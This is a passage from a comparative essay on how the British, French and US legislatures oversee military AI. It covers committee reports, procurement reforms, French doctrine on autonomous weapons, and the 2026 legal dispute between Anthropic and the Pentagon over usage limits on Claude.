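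The peers and the ministry seemed to agree about human control, but they may have meant different things by it. The ministry promised "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context, and it counted decisions made at any point in a system's life, including design and testing. On this view, a weapon could be under human control because engineers had limited its behaviour a year earlier, even if nobody looked at the target on the day of the attack. The ministry said that a high-speed air defence system might need more autonomy than a weapon in a city. The peers had said that control was particularly important when a system selects and attacks targets, but the ministry's reply did not set a minimum for that moment.

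The government ended its reply by saying that the committee's overall message mirrored its own approach. Drone Wars UK criticised the reply in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024). Computer Weekly reported that peers were divided when the Lords debated the matter on 19 April 2024. Some criticised the government for declining to limit autonomous weapons, while others thought too much caution would leave Britain behind its opponents. Ministers could therefore point to support for their position in the Lords.

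### A Commons committee that wanted more speed

Two weeks after the peers reported, a sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee opened an inquiry into whether Britain had enough capacity and expertise to develop military AI. It held hearings in February and March 2024. The general election that July interrupted the inquiry, and the full committee finished it in the new Parliament. Its report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, came out on 10 January 2025. Seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to Labour, the governing party, but most of the report's criticism concerned the ministry's conduct under the Conservatives.

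The MPs found a "say-do gap" between what ministers and officers said about AI and what the ministry did. In its 2022 AI strategy, the ministry had told every part of defence to respond within six months. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published its own strategy. The MPs thought the one-star officer who led the Defence AI Centre was too junior to change how the services worked. They also said that talented small companies could build prototypes for the ministry but rarely won contracts large enough for them to grow.

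The MPs wanted the ministry to become "AI-native", meaning that staff would turn to AI by instinct when solving problems. They said the chief of the defence staff should lead the change and the ministry should publish an action plan with measures of progress. They also wanted the ministry to set aside a fund to turn successful prototypes into equipment, speed up security clearance for small companies and teach officers more about AI. They urged it to take more risks and learn from failures, as technology companies do.

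The committee published the government's reply on 4 April 2025. Of the committee's main requests, the fund has since made the most progress. The Strategic Defence Review, which the government published in June 2025, recommended a protected Defence AI Investment Fund. In October a minister reported "good progress" in a written answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament as *Defence* (2025), but said that the scope would have to wait for the ministry's investment plan, which was still unfinished in March 2026. The ministry's leaders have also taken up the committee's theme. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* is a joint letter to staff calling for radical change across the department. The letter only calls for change, though, and the delayed fund is a fair example of the gap between talk and action that the MPs had complained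 about.

The two reports differ so much partly because the sub-committee chose not to duplicate the Lords' work and did not invite evidence on ethics, accountability or lethal force. Its witnesses included managers from Palantir, Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Leonardo and the British AI company Faculty, who naturally talked about slow contracts and unclear demand. The war in Ukraine also gave MPs a reason to worry about falling behind. Some MPs represent places such as Barrow and Plymouth, where many jobs depend on defence, whereas peers have no constituents, and this probably influenced which questions seemed urgent.

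Emma Lewell-Buck, who had chaired the sub-committee, told the Commons that progress should always come with a strong ethical framework and "a human in the loop", according to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The two committees' advice can be compatible, since a ministry could buy quickly and still test carefully. But no committee had to decide what to do when a faster purchase means less testing, so ministers could decide that themselves and cite Parliament in support of whichever choice they made.

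The division of labour left another gap. The Lords looked at weapons and the Commons at industrial capacity, so neither concentrated on decision-support systems, on which Britain was about to spend a good deal more.

### Dependable AI and the targeting web

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published the detailed rules it had promised the Lords, which it had told them to expect early that year. The rules, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the ministry's ethical principles to AI of every kind, including decision support. The ministry calls JSP 936 the principal framework for safe and responsible adoption. Each part of the ministry has named a senior officer for responsible AI, who must check that that part has the right processes.

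These rules address some of what falls between the two committees' remits, and on paper they cover more than Directive 3000.09. Like the directive, though, they are departmental policy, and the ministry can change them without asking Parliament. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) gives outsiders something to examine, and a committee could call those officers to give evidence on it.

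The rules will soon face a hard test in the "digital targeting web" that the Strategic Defence Review promised by 2027. The network would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services so that, for example, a ship could pass a target to a drone. The government said it would spend more than £1 billion on it. In February 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard said in a written answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), that AI could improve several stages of targeting by handling information faster and more consistently, while the forces kept to their legal obligations. He did not say how long a person should have to check a target. Neither the targeting web nor the review that proposed it needed Parliament's approval.

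### The Palantir contract

On 30 December 2025 the ministry signed a three-year, £240.6 million agreement with Palantir, to run from April 2026, according to the official contract notice, Find Tender's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*. In euros this is more than ten times the German threshold for a committee vote, and close to the size of each of the first German orders for attack drones. No British committee had to approve the agreement, and the ministry awarded it without competition because it judged that only Palantir could do the work.

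MPs examined the contract mainly because of a scandal involving Peter Mandelson, whom the government had dismissed as ambassador in Washington over his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Mandelson had held a controlling share in Global Counsel, a lobbying firm whose clients included Palantir. In February 2025 he and the prime minister had met Palantir in Washington, apparently without anyone taking minutes. On 10 February 2026 the Speaker allowed the Conservative James Cartlidge to put an urgent question, which obliges a minister to come to the Commons the same day. Cartlidge had answered the committees' questions about AI two years earlier, when he was procurement minister.

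The exchange, in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), shows the value and limits of public questioning. Pollard told MPs that the defence secretary alone had made the decision, that the data would stay in Britain under the ministry's control, and that Palantir could not change the underlying system without the ministry's consent. Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, the Labour chair of the Defence Committee, asked why there had been no competition. Pollard replied that there was a robust technical justification. The Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley pointed out that the ministry's own notice cited the "significant cost" of switching supplier, and asked what the exit strategy was. Pollard said that the ministry kept all its contracts under review.

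Several of the 25 MPs who spoke attacked Palantir's work for the Israeli military, but none asked whether British forces would use the software to choose targets or what checks would apply. The scandal over a disgraced ambassador had drawn their attention to who had lobbied whom, a more newsworthy subject than how the software would be tested.

MPs then submitted written questions. The money came from the ministry's existing budgets and needed no separate Treasury approval, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026). Another MP asked whether the defence secretary had taken advice from Mandelson or his firm. The reply, in the same source, explained where the government publishes its contracts but did not answer the question.

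The strongest tool was the humble address. The Commons had used one on 4 February to demand papers about Mandelson, and Pollard promised to comply, including by releasing relevant defence documents. The government was working with the police and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee on what it could release. A select committee acting alone could not have got this commitment, and the House got it only because the scandal had made refusal too politically damaging for the government.

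### Committee work in 2026

In 2026 the Commons science and technology committee, which has no responsibility for defence, took the Palantir question further in a report on digital government. The report asked why the ministry had awarded the contract "without a competitive tender process", according to *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS* by Good Law Project, which campaigns against the company. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that dependence on a few American suppliers left Britain "seriously exposed", Sky News reported in *Palantir's role in UK public services branded 'unacceptable' by committee report* (2026). Her committee was concerned with value for money and independence from foreign suppliers, and the contract's role in military decisions again got less attention.

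The Defence Committee held a session on the future of warfare on 3 February with three outside experts. Two of them, the retired air marshal Edward Stringer and the technology executive Keith Dear, had also contributed to its AI inquiry. On 17 March, in the third week of the war on Iran, the committee questioned the ministry's top officials about the annual accounts. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a good deal of irritation at that session. Jesse Norman complained that members had received no warning of a Treasury announcement made that morning, and Alex Baker was still waiting for a list of joint purchases she had requested from the defence secretary. The permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, apologised to Norman and said he had not known the timing either. A committee that struggles to get such a list will find it harder to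 get an account of how targeting software performs.

### Which policies changed because a committee asked

A fair test of a committee's influence is whether a policy text changed after the committee asked, in a way the ministry had not already planned. By this test, the Lords committee has had one fairly clear success. The AI ethics panel had met six times since 2021, but the ministry had not published its minutes. Within three months of the committee's request, the ministry promised to publish them, along with the panel's membership and terms. However, it said it had already begun to consider making the panel more open.

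JSP 936 fails the test because the ministry had set out its ethical principles in 2022 and was already working on the detailed rules when it answered the peers. The Palantir contract went ahead unchanged, and the definition of autonomous weapons, the policy on a new treaty and the published spending figures also stayed the same. In April 2025 a minister told the Lords that the ministry had more than 400 AI-related projects, as Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) records, but did not give their costs. The AI investment fund is a doubtful case. It appeared in the Strategic Defence Review five months after the MPs proposed something similar, but the reviewers had been at work since July 2024 and had taken their own evidence.

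The test probably underrates committees in one respect. Officials were drafting JSP 936 while the peers were questioning them, in public and in private briefings, and may have written it more carefully as a result, though nobody outside the ministry can tell. Officials also still use the reply to the Lords, a statement of policy they wrote because a committee had asked for one. The 2025 report on the ministry's responsible AI officers refers readers to it. An MP could now ask whether any update to Palantir's software has counted as a "material change", the government's own phrase for what should prompt a new legal review of a weapon. The ministry might answer that the software is not a weapon, and that answer would also be worth having on record.

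A committee has to ask the questions, and at present none has that job. The Lords appointed their committee for a single inquiry, and it stopped work after reporting. The Defence Committee is permanent, but it left ethics and lethal force to the Lords and closed its own AI inquiry in September 2025. It could take over the subject with little effort by holding one hearing a year with the responsible AI officers and asking which systems they had refused or sent back. The committee would need no new powers. The ministry would only have to agree to send the officers, and ministers would find it awkward to explain why the officers could not come.

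## Inquiry under a strong executive: the French Parliament

French committees, like British ones, can question officials and publish reports on military AI but cannot stop a purchase. A British prime minister needs the support of the Commons to stay in office, which gives backbenchers leverage over the government. In France, by contrast, the president is directly elected and heads the armed forces, and no parliamentary committee can summon the president for questioning. The National Assembly, the lower house, can bring down the prime minister's government, but the president stays in office and appoints a new one. Under Article 35 of the constitution, parliament votes on a military operation only if it lasts more than four months.

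Every few years, French members debate and amend a law that plans military spending and equipment for several years ahead, a power that British MPs lack. Their other main tools are the yearly budget and information missions, in which a few members study a subject for some months and report to their committee.

### The planning law for 2024 to 2030

Parliament passed the current planning law in July 2023. The law put the armed forces' needs at 413.3 billion euros over seven years, of which the defence budget was to supply 400 billion. It is only a plan, so members still have to approve the money in each yearly budget.

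Senators used the 2023 bill to gain some control over how the government carried out the plan. Their pressure brought 2.3 billion euros of spending forward to the first four years, according to Theatrum Belli's *LPM 2024-2030*, a commentary on the law. A Sénat report on the bill shows that they also wanted Parliament to see the ministry's annual adjustments to the plan. These adjustments matter for AI because the ministry used one to make a "priority effort" for defence AI, according to a budget opinion from the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale. A member who read only the original law would have missed it.

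Members reviewed the plan before they revised it. *L'application de la loi n° 2023-703 du 1er août 2023* (Jacques, Chenevard and Saint-Pasteur, 2025) examined how the government was applying the law. In June 2026, Jacques and Chenevard sat on the joint committee of deputies and senators that met to settle the text of the revision (Sénat, 2026). This overlap is an advantage of the French system because members who have studied a problem can later write amendments about it.

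### What the 2026 revision contains on AI

The revised plan, *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), adds 36 billion euros for 2026 to 2030. The yearly defence budget is due to rise from 57.1 billion euros in 2026 to 75.7 billion in 2030. The extra money goes to fourteen areas, including munitions, drones and the nuclear deterrent.

The plan sets goals for AI but gives it no separate budget. At the end of 2024 the forces had limited computing power and the basic parts of ARTEMIS.IA, the ministry's data-processing platform. They are to use AI on all their networks by 2030 and have a new supercomputer by 2035. The table that lists these goals gives a sum for small purchases by military units, 150 million euros a year, so the government could have given one for AI. Ministers usually cite a figure of more than 2 billion euros by 2030, which the chair of the Assembly's defence committee repeated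 in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense* (2025). In 2023 the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 52* proposed a dedicated budget of 4 billion euros. Without a separate sum in the law, members cannot easily check whether the ministry has spent what it promised, a difficulty that the US Congress also had with Maven.

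Members added a paragraph on AI to the report annexed to the law. Pouzyreff and Vignon (2026) proposed it in *Amendement n° 450*, which the Assembly adopted. The paragraph calls for the forces to integrate AI throughout, from collecting data to using it in operations and supporting decisions. It covers decision-support systems, including those that propose targets, but sets no conditions on testing or human approval.

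Other members asked the government for a yearly report on spending on AI for command, the forces' experiments with it, and its use by allies. They proposed this in the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale and again for the full house in *Amendement n° 350*, which suggests that the committee had not adopted it. They said the report would strengthen parliamentary control, though it would have been modest, since it concerned money and experiments more than rules for use.

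The revision created several reporting requirements on other subjects. The government must account by 1 December each year for the guarantees that protect the defence budget. It must also give Parliament a report on income from outside the budget in July 2027 and, within a year, an estimate of the cost of adopting encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Members added soldiers' housing and a support plan for military families to the subjects on which the government already reports. Parliament can request technical reports, as it did on encryption, and could request one on targeting software.

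Even when members amend the plan, the government may ignore the change. The Constitutional Council has held that policy aims in annexes of this kind are not legally binding. In 2024 the Senate added a catalogue of trusted drones to the plan to simplify purchases, but the executive never drew it up. Senators added it again in 2026.

### AMIAD and the members who review it

The government created the armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, by decree in April 2024, so Parliament did not vote on it. The Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024) places the agency directly under the minister. AMIAD develops software, helps build AI into weapons programmes, works with companies and researchers, and assesses risks. It had 202 staff in March 2026, including 29 researchers, and expected to have more than 300 by 2027. Since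 September 2025 it has had a supercomputer, ASGARD, that can train models on secret data.

Some of the best information on the agency comes from a Senate inquiry, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026). It describes SANGRIA, a unit within AMIAD that evaluates algorithms before the forces build them into their systems. The unit looks at the whole system, including how a person can supervise it or take back control. This is a sensible method, but AMIAD's main task is to speed up the use of AI, and it also judges whether an algorithm is safe enough. In their account of the unit, the senators do not say how many algorithms it has rejected.

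AMIAD also jointly runs PENDRAGON, a project to build a first robotic combat unit by 2027, with about twenty ground and air vehicles that cooperate autonomously. The ministry started it with a broad aim instead of detailed specifications, and lets companies and laboratories propose solutions as the project proceeds. That probably suits the technology, but it gives members of Parliament little to check the project against. Funding after 2027 is undecided. The senators want PENDRAGON to become a full weapons programme, which would make it easier for Parliament to follow.

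Several groups of members review AMIAD, mostly from time to time. The Assembly's defence committee questioned its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, in January 2025 at the request of almost all the political groups (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). Later that year it heard Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, according to another Assemblée nationale record. The committee's rapporteurs also cover the agency in their budget opinions. None of this appears to give members regular access to the risk unit's assessments.

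Members have only limited influence through the budget. The constitution bars them from proposing a net increase in spending, so those who want more money for AI have to take it from elsewhere. For example, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° II-2424* proposed moving 10 million euros from the ministry's programme for research and future policy to its programme for support services, citing AMIAD's role.

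The ministry has designated defence AI an essential security interest, according to a statement reposted in *Intelligence artificielle* on the site of AASSDN, an association of intelligence veterans. EU law uses much the same phrase for the exception that lets governments award defence contracts outside the normal rules. If the ministry relies on that exception, it may publish less about AI contracts, and members would lose one of their sources of information.

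### The weapons France rejects and the weapons it allows

In 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, promised that "Terminator" would not march in the Bastille Day parade. That November the Assembly's defence committee set up an information mission on lethal autonomous weapons. Its report, *Les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (De Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), followed almost seven months of work, about thirty hearings, and visits to Brussels and Washington.

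The two deputies thought that much of the public argument confused autonomy with automation. An automated weapon carries out actions programmed in advance, such as firing at any incoming missile. They took full autonomy to mean that a system could set its own mission. They concluded that no such weapon yet existed, though increasingly autonomous ones would appear, and that no army wanted a weapon that might disobey its commanders. They preferred international regulation to a preventive ban, and worried that the argument over killer robots would hold back French work on military AI in general.

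The defence ethics committee reached a similar position the following year. Parly had set it up in 2020, and the minister appoints its members and receives its advice. The Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie des systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021) defines a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human supervision, operates outside any chain of command, and can change its own goals beyond its original programming. The committee rejected such weapons, and the government considers them incompatible with the law of war.

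The committee accepted what it called lethal weapons that integrate autonomy, known by the French initials SALIA. They must stay under a human chain of command and comply with the law of war. Commanders set the mission, the targets, the area, the period and the rules of engagement, and the weapon may carry out some tasks by itself within those limits.

France therefore rejects a much narrower class of weapons than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system covers. If an officer tells a group of drones to attack any armoured vehicle in a certain valley for the next two hours, and nobody approves the individual strikes, the drones are autonomous weapons by the usual definition. Under the French distinction they could be SALIA, because they obey an officer and do not change their own mission. France can thus oppose fully autonomous weapons at the UN and still buy weapons that many others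 would call autonomous.

Members of Parliament disagree about what the distinction requires. Pribetich (2026), in *En faveur d'un traité juridiquement contraignant prévoyant des interdictions et des réglementations*, a report for the Assembly's European affairs committee, describes SALIA as weapons that leave the final decision to attack to a person. The senators hold that the operator sets the conditions in advance, supervises and can interrupt, but need not approve each use of force. The drones in the valley would meet the senators' definition but probably not Pribetich's.

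Pribetich, a Socialist deputy, also argues that the distinction is too formal and easy to get around. A state could build weapons just below the threshold and switch them to a higher level of autonomy during a war, perhaps with only a software update.

The government based its policy on the committee's 2021 opinion, so Parliament has only a small part in deciding how much autonomy French weapons may have. Members can read the opinions, question the people who wrote them and criticise the policy, but the minister can adopt or change it without a vote. The committee's advice can still be independent, and the 2021 opinion did rule something out, but the minister appoints its members. Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, by comparison, reports to the Bundestag.

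The senators cite the committee's second opinion on AI, from January 2025, in which it said that intense wars and mass attacks will probably require more automation of some functions. Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected that the committee had changed its position by advising that the forces be able to vary the degree of automation with the circumstances. Pribetich thought the new opinion continued the old one. If the position did change, the change did not need Parliament's approval.

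### Two parliamentary answers in the summer of 2026

Le Gleut and the other two senators published their report, with 17 recommendations, on 7 July 2026. They found that France was not ready for a war of robots and that its work on drones, drone defence and AI lacked a common plan. The forces often erase the data from training flights, and AMIAD sometimes has to send staff to collect data in person. The senators want robotics and AI to become the backbone of the conventional forces. They also want at least 1 billion euros for a programme modelled on Britain's Asgard, which links sensors, AI and weapons.

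They recommend that France develop ever more autonomous systems for defence, without adding rules that would slow the technology down. Their best argument is that a crew facing fifty drones at once cannot approve fifty shots quickly enough. They also argue that when machines fight machines, the idea of a lethal weapon loses its meaning. This is less convincing, because they describe air defence in their own report as facing a continuous range of threats that includes helicopters and piloted aircraft. A system meant for drones could therefore end up firing at people.

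The report came two weeks after the joint committee had met on the planning law, too late to affect it. An earlier inquiry suggests that any effect may take years. In 2021 a Senate report urged the forces to buy cheap, expendable drones, but the 2023 law gave about 90 per cent of its 5 billion euros for drones to a few large programmes. The 2026 revision raised the total to 8.4 billion and put more emphasis on smaller drones. The Senate's rapporteur for that bill was Cédric Perrin, one of the four senators who wrote the 2021 report. Senators also doubled the 2035 targets for tactical drones. The war in Ukraine probably did more than the report to change minds, but the report had prepared some of the people who wrote the amendments.

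In the Assembly, by contrast, Pribetich and other Socialists proposed a resolution asking the EU to agree a common position and promote a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They timed it for the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement under which states have discussed the subject since 2013. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026) records the foreign affairs committee's debate on 15 July. Speakers from parties ranging from the far-right National Rally to the Greens supported the resolution, while the centre-right Horizons group insisted that it leave room for partly autonomous weapons. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green, said French doctrine was unclear about weapons whose autonomy commanders could vary, and wanted deputies, researchers and campaign groups to help write the doctrine.

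A resolution of this kind cannot bind the government. Pribetich assured colleagues that members were not negotiators and that the vote would only indicate to the executive what they wanted.

### Members who are informed but seldom decide

Defenders of the French arrangement can point to its continuity. The Assembly brought down one government in December 2024 and another in September 2025, but the 2025 defence budget stayed at the 50.5 billion euros planned in 2023. Companies and officers need that stability to develop equipment over ten years, and a yearly fight like the one over the American defence bill would make such development harder.

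Secrecy is another argument for keeping papers from members of parliament. The revised planning law raises deliveries of loitering munitions by 400 per cent over the original target for 2026 to 2030, but the number is confidential because publishing it would help an enemy. The Senate committee has shown it can work under such limits by giving an earlier report on defending the Paris Olympics against drones only to the president, the prime minister and the armed forces minister. Secrecy is a good reason to keep papers from the public but a weaker one for keeping them from members, since the Bundestag's budget committee reads restricted contract papers before it votes.

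The nuclear deterrent is the strongest argument for a powerful president. An enemy must believe that France could respond within minutes, and that would be less believable if the president had to consult Parliament first. But this argument applies to a decision that cannot wait, so it does not explain why the minister alone should decide, years in advance, how much autonomy a drone may have.

Critics argue that members have little power to act on the large amount of information they receive. They can approve money, but the ministry controls how fast it spends it. The senators found that only about 1.4 billion of the roughly 5.5 billion euros planned for drones up to 2030 had been spent or budgeted by 2026. More than half of that was budgeted for 2026, and the ministry may not yet have spent it. Members have backed wider use of AI in a law, but they expressed their worries about autonomous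 weapons in a resolution, which the government can ignore.

The 2026 law brings forward the next review of defence strategy from June 2028 to July 2027, a few months after the presidential election, and requires the government to consult Parliament during it. Members of Parliament could use the review to ask for a say in the rules on SALIA and for a yearly report on which weapons the ministry has placed in that class.

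## The case for leaving control to the executive

In France the armed forces minister can decide, without a parliamentary vote, how much autonomy a weapon may have. Some officials and officers in other democracies think the executive should have this power everywhere. They accept that legislatures vote the money, but they would let ministers and commanders choose the software, set the rules for using it and decide how fast to adopt it. The Trump administration has argued for this openly, and in 2026 its position led to a court fight with the AI company Anthropic over who may limit what American forces do with AI.

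### Speed, secrecy and a single chain of command

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, argued for speed in an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026 by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told the forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning a model that does not reliably behave as people intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The argument is serious because both sides in Ukraine change their drones and their jamming within weeks. A force that waits a year for permission to update its software may send soldiers out with equipment the enemy has already learned to defeat.

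Supporters also say that the people who use these weapons are already accountable for how they use them. The law of war applies to an attack whatever software helped to plan it, and an officer who orders an unlawful attack can face a court martial. Armed forces rely on unity of command, the principle that one commander is responsible for each operation. A committee that fixed how long an officer must study a target would take part in the decision without being held responsible if soldiers died because the officer was slow.

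Another argument is that legislators know too little, because many lack staff and security clearances, and that they leak secrets. Patrick Leahy, for example, left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after showing a reporter an unreleased draft report. But executives leak too. In March 2025 Hegseth posted the timing of air strikes on Yemen in a group chat that mistakenly included a journalist. A government could also give legislators the staff and clearances they lack.

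Detailed rules also go out of date. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, while Congress passes one defence law a year. A statute that set an accuracy test for this year's models could be useless for next year's. This is a good argument against putting technical detail in law but a poor one against limiting what a system may do, because a rule that a person must approve each strike would mean the same thing with any model.

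Some conclude from these arguments that existing law is enough, as the British government told the Lords committee. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires commanders to take precautions, but it sets no maximum error rate for targeting software, no testing standard and no minimum time for checking a target.

A more modest position is that software needs lighter oversight than ships or aircraft because it changes too often to go through the same approvals. The Bundestag accepted part of this argument in its procurement law of February 2026. Someone can hold this view and still want firm limits on a few functions, such as attacks without an operator's approval.

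Others object mainly to suppliers deciding how armed forces use what they buy. They say elected governments should decide this. That leaves plenty of room for parliaments, which are elected too, but in practice the Trump administration has taken it to mean that the president and the defence secretary decide.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth's strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven projects, each under a single leader who must show progress every month and demonstrate a first result within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

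The strategy treats many of the Pentagon's own checks as obstacles, and Hegseth listed testing, certification, contracting and security approvals among the "blockers" to remove. In a speech that month, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It could therefore waive Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute and which Hegseth did not exempt, though it may never do so because the directive has its own waiver procedure. Even so, the board's power makes it much more important whether Congress has written a safeguard into law or left it to departmental policy.

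Hegseth asked officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much the forces use it and what it does for their missions. He did not ask them to count its errors. Exercises that make little use of AI may lose funding. An officer who reports that a system isn't ready will therefore worsen most of the measures by which superiors judge the programme.

He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. Under such a clause, the supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows. The clause protects people only as well as the law does, and Congress had enacted few limits on military AI.

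### What the 2026 defence law simplified

Many members of Congress agreed that the Pentagon was slow. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* calls the purchasing system "too slow, rigid, and bureaucratic" and says that a new capability can take more than a decade to reach the forces. Congress included parts of the committee's proposals, known as the SPEED Act, and of the Senate's FoRGED Act in the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year. *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025) found that many of their provisions survived in a weaker form.

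| Subject | What Congress simplified | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Military requirements | The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, no longer approves each service's own requirements | The council still examines needs that the services share |
| Management | One executive runs a portfolio of programmes and can make trade-offs between them | Existing budgets and legal limits still apply |
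| Commercial products | Officials start with commercial products and need senior-level paperwork to choose anything else | Buying other products may become slower |
| Accounting and audit | Companies new to defence get more exemptions | Congress dropped a plan to treat all of them as commercial suppliers |
| Subcontractors | Defence-specific rules no longer pass to them automatically | The effect depends on enforcement |
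| Services paid for by use | The Pentagon can buy this way permanently, where it previously had only temporary authority | It does not have to |

One section of the law also repeals or amends 86 older provisions, according to Holland & Knight. The Senate Armed Services Committee had promised more than 100 in its *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*. The repealed rules listed in GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* include limits on starting work before the two sides settle a contract's terms, on treating major weapons as commercial products, and on prototype projects.

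The most important review to end was the council's approval of each service's requirements. Congress gave up much less of its own oversight. It dropped a broader plan to overhaul reporting, demanded fuller justification for contracts awarded without competition, and required yearly reports on the Golden Dome missile defence programme. It also strengthened military legal advice, a safeguard that supporters of executive control rely on. According to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, the services must provide enough qualified military lawyers to commanders who plan operations, and Congress must be told why if a service's top lawyer is removed.

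These reforms matter more for AI than for most equipment because the leading models are commercial products that come with the supplier's terms of use. In 2026 one supplier refused to give up two of its terms.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first treat the bans as a security risk. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to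 $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but wanted assurances on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The limits depended entirely on the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its terms by technical means.

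Michael thought Anthropic was claiming a part in military decisions. He said its leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Even so, a commander could reasonably worry about having to call a supplier during a battle.

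On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without usage limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

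Amodei refused on the 26th. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Within hours OpenAI, a rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

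### Two designations and two courts

The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt it or deny its use. Hegseth sent letters about the decision to committees of Congress, but he did not tell them what less drastic measures he had considered and did not need their consent. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here".

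Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law in a federal court in California, and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the first on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second on 8 April, during the war on Iran. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

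In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its powers under the 2010 law. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. Anthropic had shown, without rebuttal, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. Lin also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

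Supporters of the administration thought she had discounted the military's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) stressed the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An earlier analysis on the legal site Lawfare agreed that Claude raised real questions of reliability for the government, but concluded that the designation exceeded what the statute allowed.

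Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law but applied the 2018 law's broader wording, under which Anthropic's motives did not matter. They reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had blocked some government requests. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

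The majority's best point was that the Pentagon needs newer versions of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic decides how to train them, even if the Pentagon may be able to stop the company from touching a model it already has. The evidence of blocked requests looks weaker. Lin described one such incident at the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

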